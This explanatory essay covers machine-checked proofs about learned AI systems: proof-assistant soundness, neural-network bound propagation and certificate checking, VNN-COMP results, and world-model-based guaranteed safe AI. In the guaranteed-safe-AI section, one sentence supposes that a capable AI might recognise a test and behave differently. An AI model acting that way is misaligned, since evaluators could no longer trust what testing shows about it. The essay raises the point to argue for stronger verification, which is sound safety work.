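# Machine-checked proofs about learned AI systems, and the gap between formal symbols and what they stand for

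## What a machine-checked proof says, and about what

A proof assistant is a program that checks, line by line, mathematical proofs written in it by people or AI systems. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Agda and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them to make sure that long arguments have no gaps, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its written specification. *Propositions as Types* (Wadler, 2015) mentions a well-known example of each use, both from Rocq: a proof of the four-colour theorem, and CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

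Some researchers in AI safety would like the same assurance for AI systems, because a proof covers every input the theorem mentions, not just those somebody tested. But most AI systems now learn their behaviour from data instead of being programmed with it, and words such as "harm" or "safe" have to be turned into symbols before a proof can use them. Some researchers want to prove theorems about the trained network itself. Others would rather prove that a system is safe relative to a mathematical model of its surroundings, or verify only the ordinary software around the network. Sceptics doubt that what is proved about symbols holds in the world. To judge between these positions, one has to know what a checked proof establishes in a simple case.

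### Strings and structures

Every proof assistant works with a formal language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) describes such a language as a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, built up by a few rules. A predicate letter followed by the right number of names is a formula. A formula with a negation sign in front of it is also a formula, and so are two formulas joined by "and", "or" or an arrow, inside brackets. Similar rules cover "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). None of these rules depends on meaning, so a program can apply them using only the shapes of the strings.

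Meaning comes from an interpretation, which assigns objects, functions and relations to the symbols. The result is a structure: a collection of things for "for all" to range over, with labels that tie each symbol to something in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* uses four axioms as an example, each of which holds for all x, y and z:

- x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z
- x + 0 = x
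- x + (−x) = 0
- x + y = y + x

The integers with ordinary addition make all four true. The positive fractions do too, if "+" stands for multiplication, "0" for the number one and "−x" for one divided by x. A clock with only two hours, 0 and 1, on which 1 + 1 = 0, also makes them true. When a structure I makes a sentence S true, logicians write I ⊨ S and call I a model of S.

Deriving a formula differs from finding it true in a structure. A derivation is a list of formulas in which each line is an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as "from A and A → B, write B". If a derivation leads from a set of sentences Σ to a sentence σ, logicians write Σ ⊢ σ. This is a fact about strings (syntax), and a machine can check it. The corresponding fact about meaning (semantics) is written Σ ⊨ σ, which means that every structure that makes all of Σ true also makes σ true. Nobody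 could check that directly, because there are infinitely many structures.

The soundness theorem connects the two. In the form that the University of Birmingham's *The Soundness Theorem for first-order logic* gives it:

if Σ ⊢ σ, then Σ ⊨ σ.

A derivation never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever the symbols stand for. Notes from Harvey Mudd College sketch why this holds for a simpler logic without "for all". Each rule preserves truth, so by induction on the length of the derivation, every line is true whenever the assumptions behind it are. The converse, called completeness, also holds for first-order logic, the standard logic with "for all" and "there exists".

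The sentence "for all x, if x + x = 0 then x = 0" is true of the integers but false on the two-hour clock, where 1 + 1 = 0 and 1 is not 0. The clock satisfies all four axioms, so by soundness the sentence cannot be derived from them.

However, soundness is conditional. It guarantees that σ is true in every structure where Σ is true, but not that Σ is true in the structure somebody cares about. If Σ contradicts itself, no structure makes it true, as the Open Logic Project notes. Every formula is then derivable from Σ, and the theorem holds vacuously. Axioms also don't pick out one structure from the many that satisfy them. In 1882 the geometer Moritz Pasch insisted that the axioms of geometry show only how the concepts relate, not what "point" and "line" mean, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees. The same would be true of a symbol "Harm" that had axioms but no definition, which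 logicians call an uninterpreted term.

### Proofs as functions

Lean, Rocq and Agda use dependent type theory, a richer language than first-order logic. Every expression in it has a type, as in many programming languages. The number 3 has the type Nat, for natural numbers, and a function from numbers to truth values has the type Nat → Bool. The types are called dependent because they can contain values. Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, gives the example of Vector α n, the type of lists that hold exactly n elements of type α. A function that takes a number n and returns a list of n zeros has the type (n : Nat) → Vector Nat n, so the type of its output depends on its input.

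Such types can express theorems. In 1934 the logician Haskell Curry noticed that the type of a function from A to B can be read as the proposition "A implies B". William Howard extended the observation in a manuscript he circulated in 1969 and published in 1980. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, with a tag to show which. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Howard proposed new types, now called dependent types, to express "for all" and "there exists". The match between propositions and types, and between proofs and programs, is called the Curry-Howard correspondence. Wadler adds that, at a deeper level, simplifying a proof corresponds to running a program.

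Take a controller for the heater in a water tank. It receives a temperature reading x, a whole number, and returns a power setting in per cent. Three definitions are enough:

- policy x = max(0, 60 − x)
- InRange x means 0 ≤ x ≤ 100
- Safe u means u ≤ 80

The policy is about the smallest neural network possible: one unit with weight −1 and bias 60, and then the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorem is

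∀ x, InRange x → Safe (policy x).

As a proposition, this means that the power setting is at most 80 for every reading in range. As a type, it describes functions that take a number x and a proof h that x is in range, and return a proof that policy x is at most 80. Writing such a function is the same as proving the theorem. The function extracts from h a proof that x is at least 0, so 60 − x is at most 60 and therefore at most 80. Zero is also at most 80, so the larger of the two is as well. Applying the function to 25 gives a proof of "if 25 is in range, then Safe (policy 25)". Applying that to a proof that 25 lies between 0 and 100 gives a proof that 35 is at most 80. Lean's tutorial states the general rule that applying a proof of a "for all" statement to any particular t gives a proof of the statement for t.

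The policy is the function that controls the heater. The proof here is a separate function that refers to the policy, and nobody needs to run the proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a proof carries no information beyond the fact that the proposition is true.

Sometimes a program's type is its specification. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues) does this in Agda for automated planning, an older branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In its example, a robot has blocks a, b and c on a table and has to stack a on b and b on c. The type records the starting facts and the goal, and the program is the plan: pick up b, put it on c, pick up a, put it on b. For each action, the type checker confirms that the preconditions hold at that point, such as the robot's hand being empty, and then updates the list of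 facts. If the plan type-checks, it solves the stated problem.

Another variant, homotopy type theory, treats types as something like spaces. nLab's *homotopy type theory* lists among the theory's advantages the univalence axiom, which allows equivalent types to be treated as equal.

### What the kernel checks

Finding a proof can take large and complicated software. Users of Lean or Rocq usually write tactics, short commands that call search procedures to fill in the details, and a language model can also write the tactics. None of this has to be correct, because it only produces a proof term in a small core language, and a separate component, the kernel, checks that term. Rocq's documentation describes the kernel as a type checker that verifies that terms have their expected types. In Lean's decisive step, described in the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel infers the type of the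 proof term and tests whether it matches the type that the user stated as the theorem. Two expressions match if they compute to the same thing. Logicians call the separation of untrusted search from a small trusted checker the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician whose Automath system was a forerunner of these tools.

A small kernel also makes it practical to write a second checker. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote a complete checker for Lean in Lean itself. It runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official C++ checker and can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. When both checkers are used, an error in one does harm only if the other misses the same false proof. Because Lean can express theorems about Lean programs, Carneiro could also prove parts of the kernel correct.

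However many checkers accept a proof, a reader must still trust the logic and the axioms. The soundness theorem above covers first-order logic, so Lean's type theory needs its own soundness argument. Lean's logic comes with three standard axioms: that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that related elements become equal when a user forms a quotient. Users can declare others, which the kernel accepts without proof. If someone adds the axiom "for every u, Safe u", the heater theorem has a one-line proof. So does 1 = 0, because the new axiom implies that 81 is at most 80, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, and its reference manual warns that a theorem that uses a custom axiom is valid only relative to that axiom.

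The manual also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel checks only the proof. In the heater example, it confirms that the policy never exceeds 80, but not that 80 is a sensible limit. Translating the typed text into the core language also needs some care, because the elaborator, which does the translation, fills in a good deal that the user left out. For proofs from a source that might be hostile, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, the manual recommends that a person write the statement in a separate trusted file. A tool then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

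A theorem about the policy concerns a term in Lean's core language. To extend it to the executable file on a controller, one must also trust the Lean compiler, which produces C code, and the C compiler, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains. One must also trust any hand-written replacements for Lean functions and the hardware that runs the program.

### Solvers and model checkers

Formal verification tools also include SMT solvers and model checkers. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") searches for values that make a formula true, with arithmetic and similar theories built in. To verify the heater, an engineer has the solver search for a counterexample to the theorem, which would be a whole number x between 0 and 100 for which max(0, 60 − x) is greater than 80. The solver reports that there is none. If the weight had the wrong sign, so that the policy was max(0, 60 + x),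 the solver could return x = 21, where the power is 81. A proof assistant gives less help in that situation, because when the attempted proof fails, the user has to work out whether the theorem is false or the attempt was poor. A model checker takes a description of a system as states and the steps between them, explores the reachable states, and returns a sequence of steps that leads to a violation if it finds one.

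Both tools demand less of the user than a proof assistant does, as long as the problem fits. But a solver can run for hours and stop without an answer, which reveals little about the problem. Proof assistants can handle any mathematics that a user can state, including induction over infinitely many cases, but someone has to produce the proof. Solvers and proof assistants also differ in what the user has to trust. When a solver reports only that no such value exists, the user has to trust the whole solver, a large and heavily optimised program, unless it also produces a certificate, data that a simpler checker can use to confirm the answer. Certificates therefore make the two approaches easy to combine. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for neural networks in Lean that can check certificates in the style of CROWN, a method that computes bounds on a network's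 outputs.

### Known weights, unknown purpose

The heater example is misleading in one respect, because someone chose its policy's weight and bias for a reason. A learned agent, a system that chooses its actions by a function fitted to data, is instead produced by training, which starts from more or less random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce an error on examples or increase a reward. The result is a file of weights, often billions of them.

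This file specifies the network exactly as a mathematical object. Anyone who has it can read every weight, and the network combines them by additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. An engineer who wants to prove something about a bridge or a patient's heart has no description this exact to start from. George and colleagues treat a learned network in Lean as both an executable program and a mathematical object. They use one formal semantics, or definition of what the network computes, both to run the network and to prove theorems about it.

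Nobody has a full specification for the learned system, meaning a formula in a fixed logic that defines what the system must do or must never do. CompCert could have one because C programs and machine code both have definitions, and the theorem relates the two. A sorting routine has an even simpler one, which requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. For a network that detects pedestrians, the formula would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and a developer who could write that definition would have little need to train a network. The training examples don't provide such a definition because they fix the right answer for only a finite number of images. Developers can still write partial specifications, such as a cap on the output, as in Safe, or a requirement that tiny changes to an image don't change its label.

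No one picks the individual weights of a trained network for a reason, and this affects the proof as well as the statement being proved. Someone who writes a sorting routine knows why it works, and the proof usually follows that reasoning. With a trained network, whoever wants a proof has to work out from the weights why the property holds, if it does.

### The two gaps

A system can fail its users because the program does not do what the specification requires (the specification-implementation gap). It can also fail them when the program meets the specification, because the specification differs from what people want to happen (the world-specification gap).

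The wrong sign in the heater's weight is a failure of the first kind. With max(0, 60 + x) the theorem is false, since a reading of 21 produces a setting of 81, so no proof of it can exist if Lean's logic is sound. A checked proof for the correct policy rules out such failures for every reading in range. An engineer could also have tested all 101 readings. But a network that takes a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has about 10<sup>1888</sup> possible inputs. A proof that treats x as arbitrary covers all of them, which no amount of testing could do.

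The proof does not address the other gap. The owner of the tank wants water that does not scald anyone, but the specification mentions neither water nor people. If the thermometer sticks at 25, the policy returns 35 for as long as the power is on. Safe holds every time, yet the water may keep getting hotter. A half-empty tank may also overheat at a setting that would be harmless in a full one. The theorem remains true in both cases. Someone could rename Safe to Blue throughout the file and the kernel would accept the same proof, because the proof depends on the definition "u ≤ 80" and not on the name.

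An engineer could improve the specification by adding the volume of water and an equation for how the water heats up and cools down, and then prove that the temperature never passes 50 degrees. That theorem would be much more useful, but it would also depend on new premises, that the equation describes this tank and that the thermometer works. Soundness takes such premises as given. The same is true of the block-stacking robot. In the Agda code of Schwaab and colleagues, the type World is defined as a list of atomic formulas such as "b is on the table". The type checker guarantees that the plan turns the initial list into one that contains the goal. If the gripper drops block b, the list will still have b on top of c.

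## The case for verifying trained networks inside a proof assistant

The most direct way to apply proof to a learned system is to prove a theorem about the trained network itself. Nobody chose the network's weights for a reason, so the proof cannot follow a designer's argument. Instead, the main technique, bound propagation, starts with a region of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, limits on what the network can output for any of them.

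Programs outside proof assistants have verified trained networks for years, and they do it much faster, so the case for using a proof assistant depends on what else it adds. George and colleagues, whose TorchLean is a broad attempt to verify networks in Lean, question which network the other programs verify. A developer usually trains a network in PyTorch, a Python library, and exports it to ONNX, a file format that other tools can read. The verifier then interprets that file with its own version of each operation. Any of these steps can change the function that the network computes. In one of their examples, a layer should add one fixed number per class to each row of a table of scores. If the program adds the numbers along the wrong axis, it doesn't crash, and the resulting table can still look plausible. The verifier may then prove a true theorem about a different network from the one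 the developer intended.

### One graph, several kinds of number

TorchLean represents a network as a computation graph. Each node is an operation, such as multiplying by a matrix or replacing negative numbers with zero (ReLU), and the edges carry arrays of numbers from one node to the next. A node can use only the results of earlier nodes, so the graph has no loops and a program can evaluate it in order. The shape of each array is part of its type, just as the type Vector α n includes a list's length n. A layer that takes 64 numbers therefore does not type-check if the previous layer outputs 10.

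The graph G has a single denotation, written ⟦G⟧, which is the function that results from working through the nodes in order. The definition leaves open what kind of number the nodes work on. The heater policy max(0, 60 − x) has a graph with an input, a linear operation and a ReLU, and it can be read in four ways:

- Over the real numbers, an input of 25.3 gives exactly 34.7.
- Over Float32, a common 32-bit number format, the calculation is the same except that each operation rounds its result.
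- Over intervals, the input [20, 30] gives the output [30, 40].
- Over affine bounds, which are linear expressions in the input plus a constant, the output for the same range is 60 − x.

A theorem about real numbers, a training run and a calculation of bounds can thus all refer to the same nodes. The shared definition also makes it possible to prove once that bounds are correct, instead of once per network. For each operation τ, someone has to prove that its interval version τ̂ never loses a possible value:

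if xᵢ ∈ γ(aᵢ) for every i, then ⟦τ⟧(x₁, …, xₖ) ∈ γ(τ̂(a₁, …, aₖ)).

Here aᵢ is the interval for the i-th input and γ(aᵢ) is the set of numbers in it. If this condition holds for every operation in a graph, it holds for the whole graph, by induction along the nodes. George and colleagues have proved such a theorem in Lean for interval bounds over the operations they support.

George and colleagues also prove that, for a restricted class of programs, translating the source code into a graph leaves the program's output unchanged for every input. A theorem for every program a user could write in TorchLean remains future work.

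### Interval bounds by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how the calculation goes and where it loses precision. Let

- h1 = relu(x1 − x2)
- h2 = relu(x1 + x2)
- y = 2·h1 − h2

and let x1 lie anywhere in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1].

The smallest possible value of x1 − x2 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the largest is 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The sum x1 + x2 has the same limits. Both intervals are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and h1 and h2 each lie in [0.8, 1.2]. For the smallest y, the method combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, which gives 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4. For the largest y, it combines the largest h1 with the smallest h2, which gives 2 × 1.2 − 0.8 = 1.6. Interval bound propagation therefore puts y in [0.4, 1.6].

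The true range is narrower. Both units are always active here, so y = 2(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = x1 − 3·x2, which ranges from 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 to 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4.

The interval [0.4, 1.6] is a sound overapproximation because it contains every value y can take, but it also includes some impossible values. To get y = 0.4, h1 would have to be 0.8, which requires x1 = 0.9, while h2 would have to be 1.2, which requires x1 = 1.1. The method does not track the fact that both units use the same x1. The interval is still tight enough to prove that y is always less than 2. The property y ≥ 0.5 is also true, but the interval method cannot prove it, so the tool should return "unknown". Each further layer combines the intervals again, so the error tends to grow with depth.

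### Affine bounds, slopes and splits

CROWN, the method whose certificates TorchLean can check, keeps track of the shared inputs. It bounds each unit by linear expressions in x1 and x2 instead of by two numbers. In the example, it keeps h1 as x1 − x2 and h2 as x1 + x2, combines them into x1 − 3·x2, and only then substitutes the input limits. The result is exactly [0.6, 1.4], which proves y ≥ 0.5.

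This works perfectly only because neither ReLU ever switches off. Suppose instead that the input z to a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. No single straight line equals relu(z) on that range, so CROWN uses one line above it and one below:

α·z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph of relu. Every choice of α gives a valid lower line, so a tool can pick the one that gives the best final bound. The α-CROWN version searches for good values of α by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks.

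If the inputs of the same small network range more widely, with x1 in [0, 2] and x2 in [−1, 1], then x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 both lie in [−1, 3], so each unit can switch off.

| Method | Bounds on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [−3, 6] |
| Affine, α = 0 everywhere | [−3, 6] |
| Affine, best α for each bound | [−2.25, 5] |
| Affine, after one split | [−2, 5] |
| True range | [−2, 5] |

For the upper limit, the upper line for h1 is ¾(x1 − x2) + ¾, and α = 1 gives h2 ≥ x1 + x2. Together they give y ≤ ½·x1 − 2½·x2 + 1½, which is at most 5. For the lower limit, the best choice is α = ⅜, which gives y ≥ −1½·x2 − ¾, which is at least −2.25.

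To close the remaining gap, a verifier can split the problem into the cases x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. In the first case, h2 is exactly x1 + x2, and taking α = ½ for the other unit gives y ≥ −2·x2, which is at least −2. In the second case, h2 is zero and y cannot be negative. This procedure is called branch and bound, and β-CROWN efficiently adds the case assumptions to the linear bounds. With n units that can switch, there may be 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so success depends on finding a few splits that tighten the bounds enough.

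### Letting an untrusted solver do the search

Software that searches for good slopes and splits is large, and much of it runs on graphics processors, but Lean does not have to repeat the search. George and colleagues have an outside solver write a certificate file containing an interval for each node, the coefficients of its linear bounds, the chosen values of α, and any assumptions about which units are on or off. A checker written in Lean then goes through the graph in order, and at each node it confirms that the shapes match, recomputes the bounds from those of earlier nodes, and compares them with the bounds in the certificate. Finally, it tests whether the bounds on the output imply the property.

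For intervals, the comparison allows the solver to be too cautious but not too confident. In the first example above, the checker computes [0.8, 1.2] for h1. It would accept a certificate with [0.7, 1.3], which is looser but true, and reject one with [0.9, 1.2]. If the solver has split the input region, the checker also has to confirm that the pieces cover all of it, because a violation could lie in a missing piece. The aim is a theorem of the form

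checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true ⟹ Φ(⟦G⟧),

where Φ is the property and C the certificate. Once this theorem holds for a checker, a bug in the solver can cost the user a proof but cannot produce a false one.

George and colleagues test the approach on a linear classifier for 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, with 64 inputs, ten outputs and 650 parameters. They check local robustness, which means that the label stays the same if each pixel value moves by at most 0.02. This holds if the lowest possible score of the correct digit exceeds the highest possible score of every other digit. The classifier labels 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the Lean checker certifies 318 of the 360 as robust, in an average of 0.032 milliseconds each. Some of the remaining images may also be robust, because this test compares scores that might never occur for the same image, just as the interval method did with h1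 and h2.

Deeper networks are harder to verify. On 30 properties of fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits, Lean's own interval method proved none and its affine method proved six. An α-CROWN solver outside Lean handled 13, but George and colleagues count those as results of their system only once the Lean checker has replayed the certificates. Importing only the solver's optimised slopes into Lean reduced the time from 22.6 to 14.2 seconds, but the number of proofs stayed at six. They conclude that further progress will probably need better intermediate bounds or splits.

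Even the six are "checked" rather than "proved", unlike the heater result. George and colleagues use "proved" for a Lean theorem and "checked" for a result that a program written in Lean has recomputed. For these 30 properties, the program used the computer's ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about, so rounding errors could in principle lead it to accept an invalid certificate. The result is much easier to audit than a solver's bare answer, but the user must trust more than the kernel.

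### From input vectors to a car on a road

Researchers have also used proof assistants other than Lean for this. In 2023 Achim Brucker and Amy Stell published a formalisation in Isabelle/HOL of feed-forward networks for classification, in which data passes from input to output without loops. George and colleagues describe it as tooling that imports models and proves safety or correctness properties of them. In Rocq, other researchers have formalised common activation functions, a converter for trained networks, and guarantees about how well a model's accuracy on its training data carries over to new data. Unlike a stand-alone solver, each of these proof assistants lets a user treat the network as one definition among others in a general logic, and so use a result about it as a step in a longer proof.

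People rarely care about a network's inputs and outputs as such. A car's controller should keep the car on the road, a requirement that involves distances in metres and the strength of the wind. But the network receives numbers that another program has computed from the sensors and usually rescaled to a convenient range, and a solver can prove properties only of those numbers. *Vehicle* (2024) calls this mismatch the embedding gap and presents a tool of the same name to bridge it. The tool links a specification to the network's training software, an automatic verifier and a proof assistant.

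A simplified car shows what the gap consists of. Let p be its distance from the centre of the road in metres, and suppose the controller moves it sideways by u at each step while the wind adds at most 0.5 metres either way. A useful property of the controller is

if |p| ≤ 2, then |p + u| ≤ 1.5.

But the network N takes s = (p + 4)/8, and the car turns its output v = N(s) into a movement u = 4v − 2. In terms of the numbers that the network handles, the same property is

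if 0.25 ≤ s ≤ 0.75, then |8s + 4·N(s) − 6| ≤ 1.5.

A solver can work on the second formula, but few people could tell from it that it concerns a car. If an engineer later changes the sensor's scaling and retrains the network, the solver may well prove the old formula for the new network, but that proof will no longer guarantee that the car stays within two metres of the centre.

Once the property is established in metres, the proof assistant can finish the argument without examining the network's internals. If the car is within two metres of the centre, the controller brings it within 1.5, the wind adds at most 0.5, and the car is still within two metres. By induction, it stays there at every later step. The solver could not have shown this alone, because it deals with one application of the network and the conclusion covers any number of steps. The network's arithmetic, however, would have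 been difficult to handle in the proof assistant.

*Vehicle* presents a proof of this modular kind for a neural car controller, which its developers believe is the first complete one to combine automatic and interactive provers. The paper describes the scenario as a toy, since real surroundings are far more complicated and a real controller also has to reach its destination and avoid obstacles. It suggests designing systems so that the safety-critical properties, such as staying on the road, remain provable while the network is free to optimise for everything else. As with the water tank, the proof takes the motion of the car and the limit on the wind as premises.

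The gap is even wider for language. In one benchmark, Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network classifies the vector, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The designers produced variants of each sentence that kept its meaning and drew the smallest box around their vectors. The verifier has to show that the network gives every point in the box the same label, but this theorem does not cover Sentence-BERT itself. Many points in the box presumably correspond to no sentence, and a user's phrasing of the question may have a vector outside the box.

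### Which properties, for which networks

An annual competition for stand-alone verifiers gives the best picture of what is feasible. Each task gives a tool a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property, find a counterexample or give up. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which looks for a counterexample and then tries CROWN bounds without splitting, settled 1,551.

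The tasks cover a wide range of sizes:

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Image classification, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Image classification, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
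| Generating road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 |
| Image classification, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The networks that generate road images are large but have only five inputs, so a tool can cut the input region into small boxes and treat each separately. This is impractical with thousands of pixels, so the tool has to split on hidden units instead. The properties of VGGNet16 also range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The winner left only 209 tasks unsettled in the whole track, so it must have settled at least 191 of the 400 tasks on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters (the CIFAR-100 networks and a similar one for TinyImageNet). VGGNet16 had only 18 tasks, so the total doesn't show whether the winner settled any of them.

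Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, appear only as small models. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the benchmark's designers cut the models to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. These models classify about 60 per cent of images correctly. The property to be verified is robustness, meaning that the classification stays the same when each colour value changes by at most one step out of 255.

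Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One 2026 benchmark uses image classifiers trained this way with recent methods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network classifies 83.5 per cent of images correctly and is provably robust on 66.0 per cent when colour values may change by up to two steps out of 255. A network trained for changes of eight steps classifies 57.2 per cent correctly and is provably robust on 35.5 per cent. Verification is also still slow in some cases. With 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks, and for one of the wider networks it failed on 14 per cent.

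These figures are for solvers' answers, which no proof kernel has checked, and the competition's results give a good reason to want such checks. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, along with 58 from nnenum and one from the winner. The real number of errors could be higher, because the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, and a false report that a property holds is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when extensive sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer calls such answers unsound, but the official count includes 204 of them. A certificate checker would accept none of these, because a failed search for violations provides no bounds to check.

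Vibecheck, which a two-person team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came second. It settled only 56 fewer tasks than α,β-CROWN and does not appear in the list of incorrect results. If AI can write competitive verifiers this quickly, people will probably rely on many whose code nobody has read closely, which makes a small checker for their output more valuable. The organisers eventually want to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

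Robustness is the most common property in the competition, but some tasks concern numerical bounds. For example, a network that predicts where a record sits in a database should never be off by more than a fixed amount. George and colleagues consider a related problem for networks that approximate the solution of a physical equation. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the network's output u should make the expression u_t + u·u_x − ν·u_xx close to zero, where the subscripts stand for rates of change in time and space and ν is the viscosity. Their method bounds u and each of these derivatives over a region and combines the bounds by interval arithmetic. The result shows that the network nearly satisfies the equation, but showing how close it is to the true solution takes a separate mathematical argument.

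The control properties come nearest to safety in the everyday sense. Many of them use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the desired state, positive elsewhere, and falls as the system moves. If V falls everywhere in a suitable region, a system that starts there settles down instead of drifting into danger. In the workflow of George and colleagues, outside software proposes both the controller and V, and Lean checks bounds on V and its rate of change over each part of the region. They have also proved that TorchLean's method for computing derivatives is correct, so the rate of change is that of the same network that runs. Doing more of the work in Lean takes much longer. One stage of the search for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in Lean with a bit-level model of Float32 arithmetic.

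The competition's control tasks have to express the physics in a format designed for networks. For a benchmark on the stability of a small drone, the designers trained a shallow network to approximate how the drone moves and joined it to the controller. When a tool verifies the controller on one of these tasks, it shows that V falls for a drone that moves as the approximating network predicts.

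## The case for proving safety relative to a model of the world

The theorems about the drone and the car depend on premises about how each moves, and any theorem about the outside world needs similar premises. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes gathering these premises in an explicit world model, which describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and then proving that the AI is safe relative to that model. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have all warned that advanced AI may threaten humanity's survival.

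Proponents of this approach argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only in conditions like those in the test. Those conditions may change as people get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A capable AI might also recognise a test and behave differently. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade only after engineers had a better theory of structures.

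### Three components

The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should state which risks society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must show that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model, through a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or something comparable. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err toward including too many possible effects rather than too few.

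An appendix states this more formally. Let S be the possible states of the world, A the system's possible actions and O its possible observations. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

where Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets. Given a state and an action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. It needs distributions for risks that have known odds, such as sensor noise, and sets for uncertainty to which nobody can attach odds. A policy chooses actions on the basis of past observations and actions. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates this number. For the water tank, the number might be the probability that the water stays below 50 degrees for a week, and the owner might accept anything from 0.999 upwards.

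A world model lets people write specifications that they could not otherwise write. A pedestrian is hard to define in terms of pixels, but a world model can represent one as an object with a position and a speed, and the specification can require that the car never touches a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest specifying safety for the whole car rather than for its object detector. This moves part of the difficulty into the world model, which has to describe the images that the camera might produce when somebody is standing at the kerb.

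The approach also doesn't require anyone to understand the network. The verifier can check a policy before deployment, or check each output before it takes effect and block any it cannot approve. This may be easier than proving something about the network's internals, because the rules of a domain are often simpler than the skill needed to do well in it. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that in some domains the rules could be more complex than the skill.

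### A rough model that is never wrong

A world model does not have to be exact to support a proof. The policy for the water tank sets the power to max(0, 60 − x) per cent when the thermometer reads x degrees. Suppose that engineers have measured the tank and found that the following holds in every minute:

- Each per cent of power warms the water by between 0.02 and 0.06 degrees.
- For each degree by which the water is warmer than the room, it loses between 0.03 and 0.1 degrees.
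- The room is between 5 and 25 degrees.
- The thermometer is correct to the nearest degree.

If the water is at 40 degrees, the heater runs at 20 per cent power. Over the next minute, the heater adds between 0.4 and 1.2 degrees and the water loses between 0.45 and 3.5 degrees to the room, so it ends up between 36.9 and 40.75 degrees. The model allows any temperature in this range, without assigning probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds whichever possibility occurs.

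Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, since a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be a general AI. The tank's model can allow for a bath in any minute, with cold water replacing the hot, instead of predicting when somebody will run one. The proof then has to cover every possible pattern of baths.

For some purposes the model can be much rougher. It could have just two states, Cool for water below 50 degrees and Hot for everything else, where Cool is always followed by Cool and Hot can be followed by either. This model is a sound abstraction of the tank, also called a sound overapproximation, if it allows every step the real tank can take. More precisely, if a(T) is the label for temperature T, the model must allow a step from a(T) to a(T′) whenever the water can go from T to T′ in one minute.

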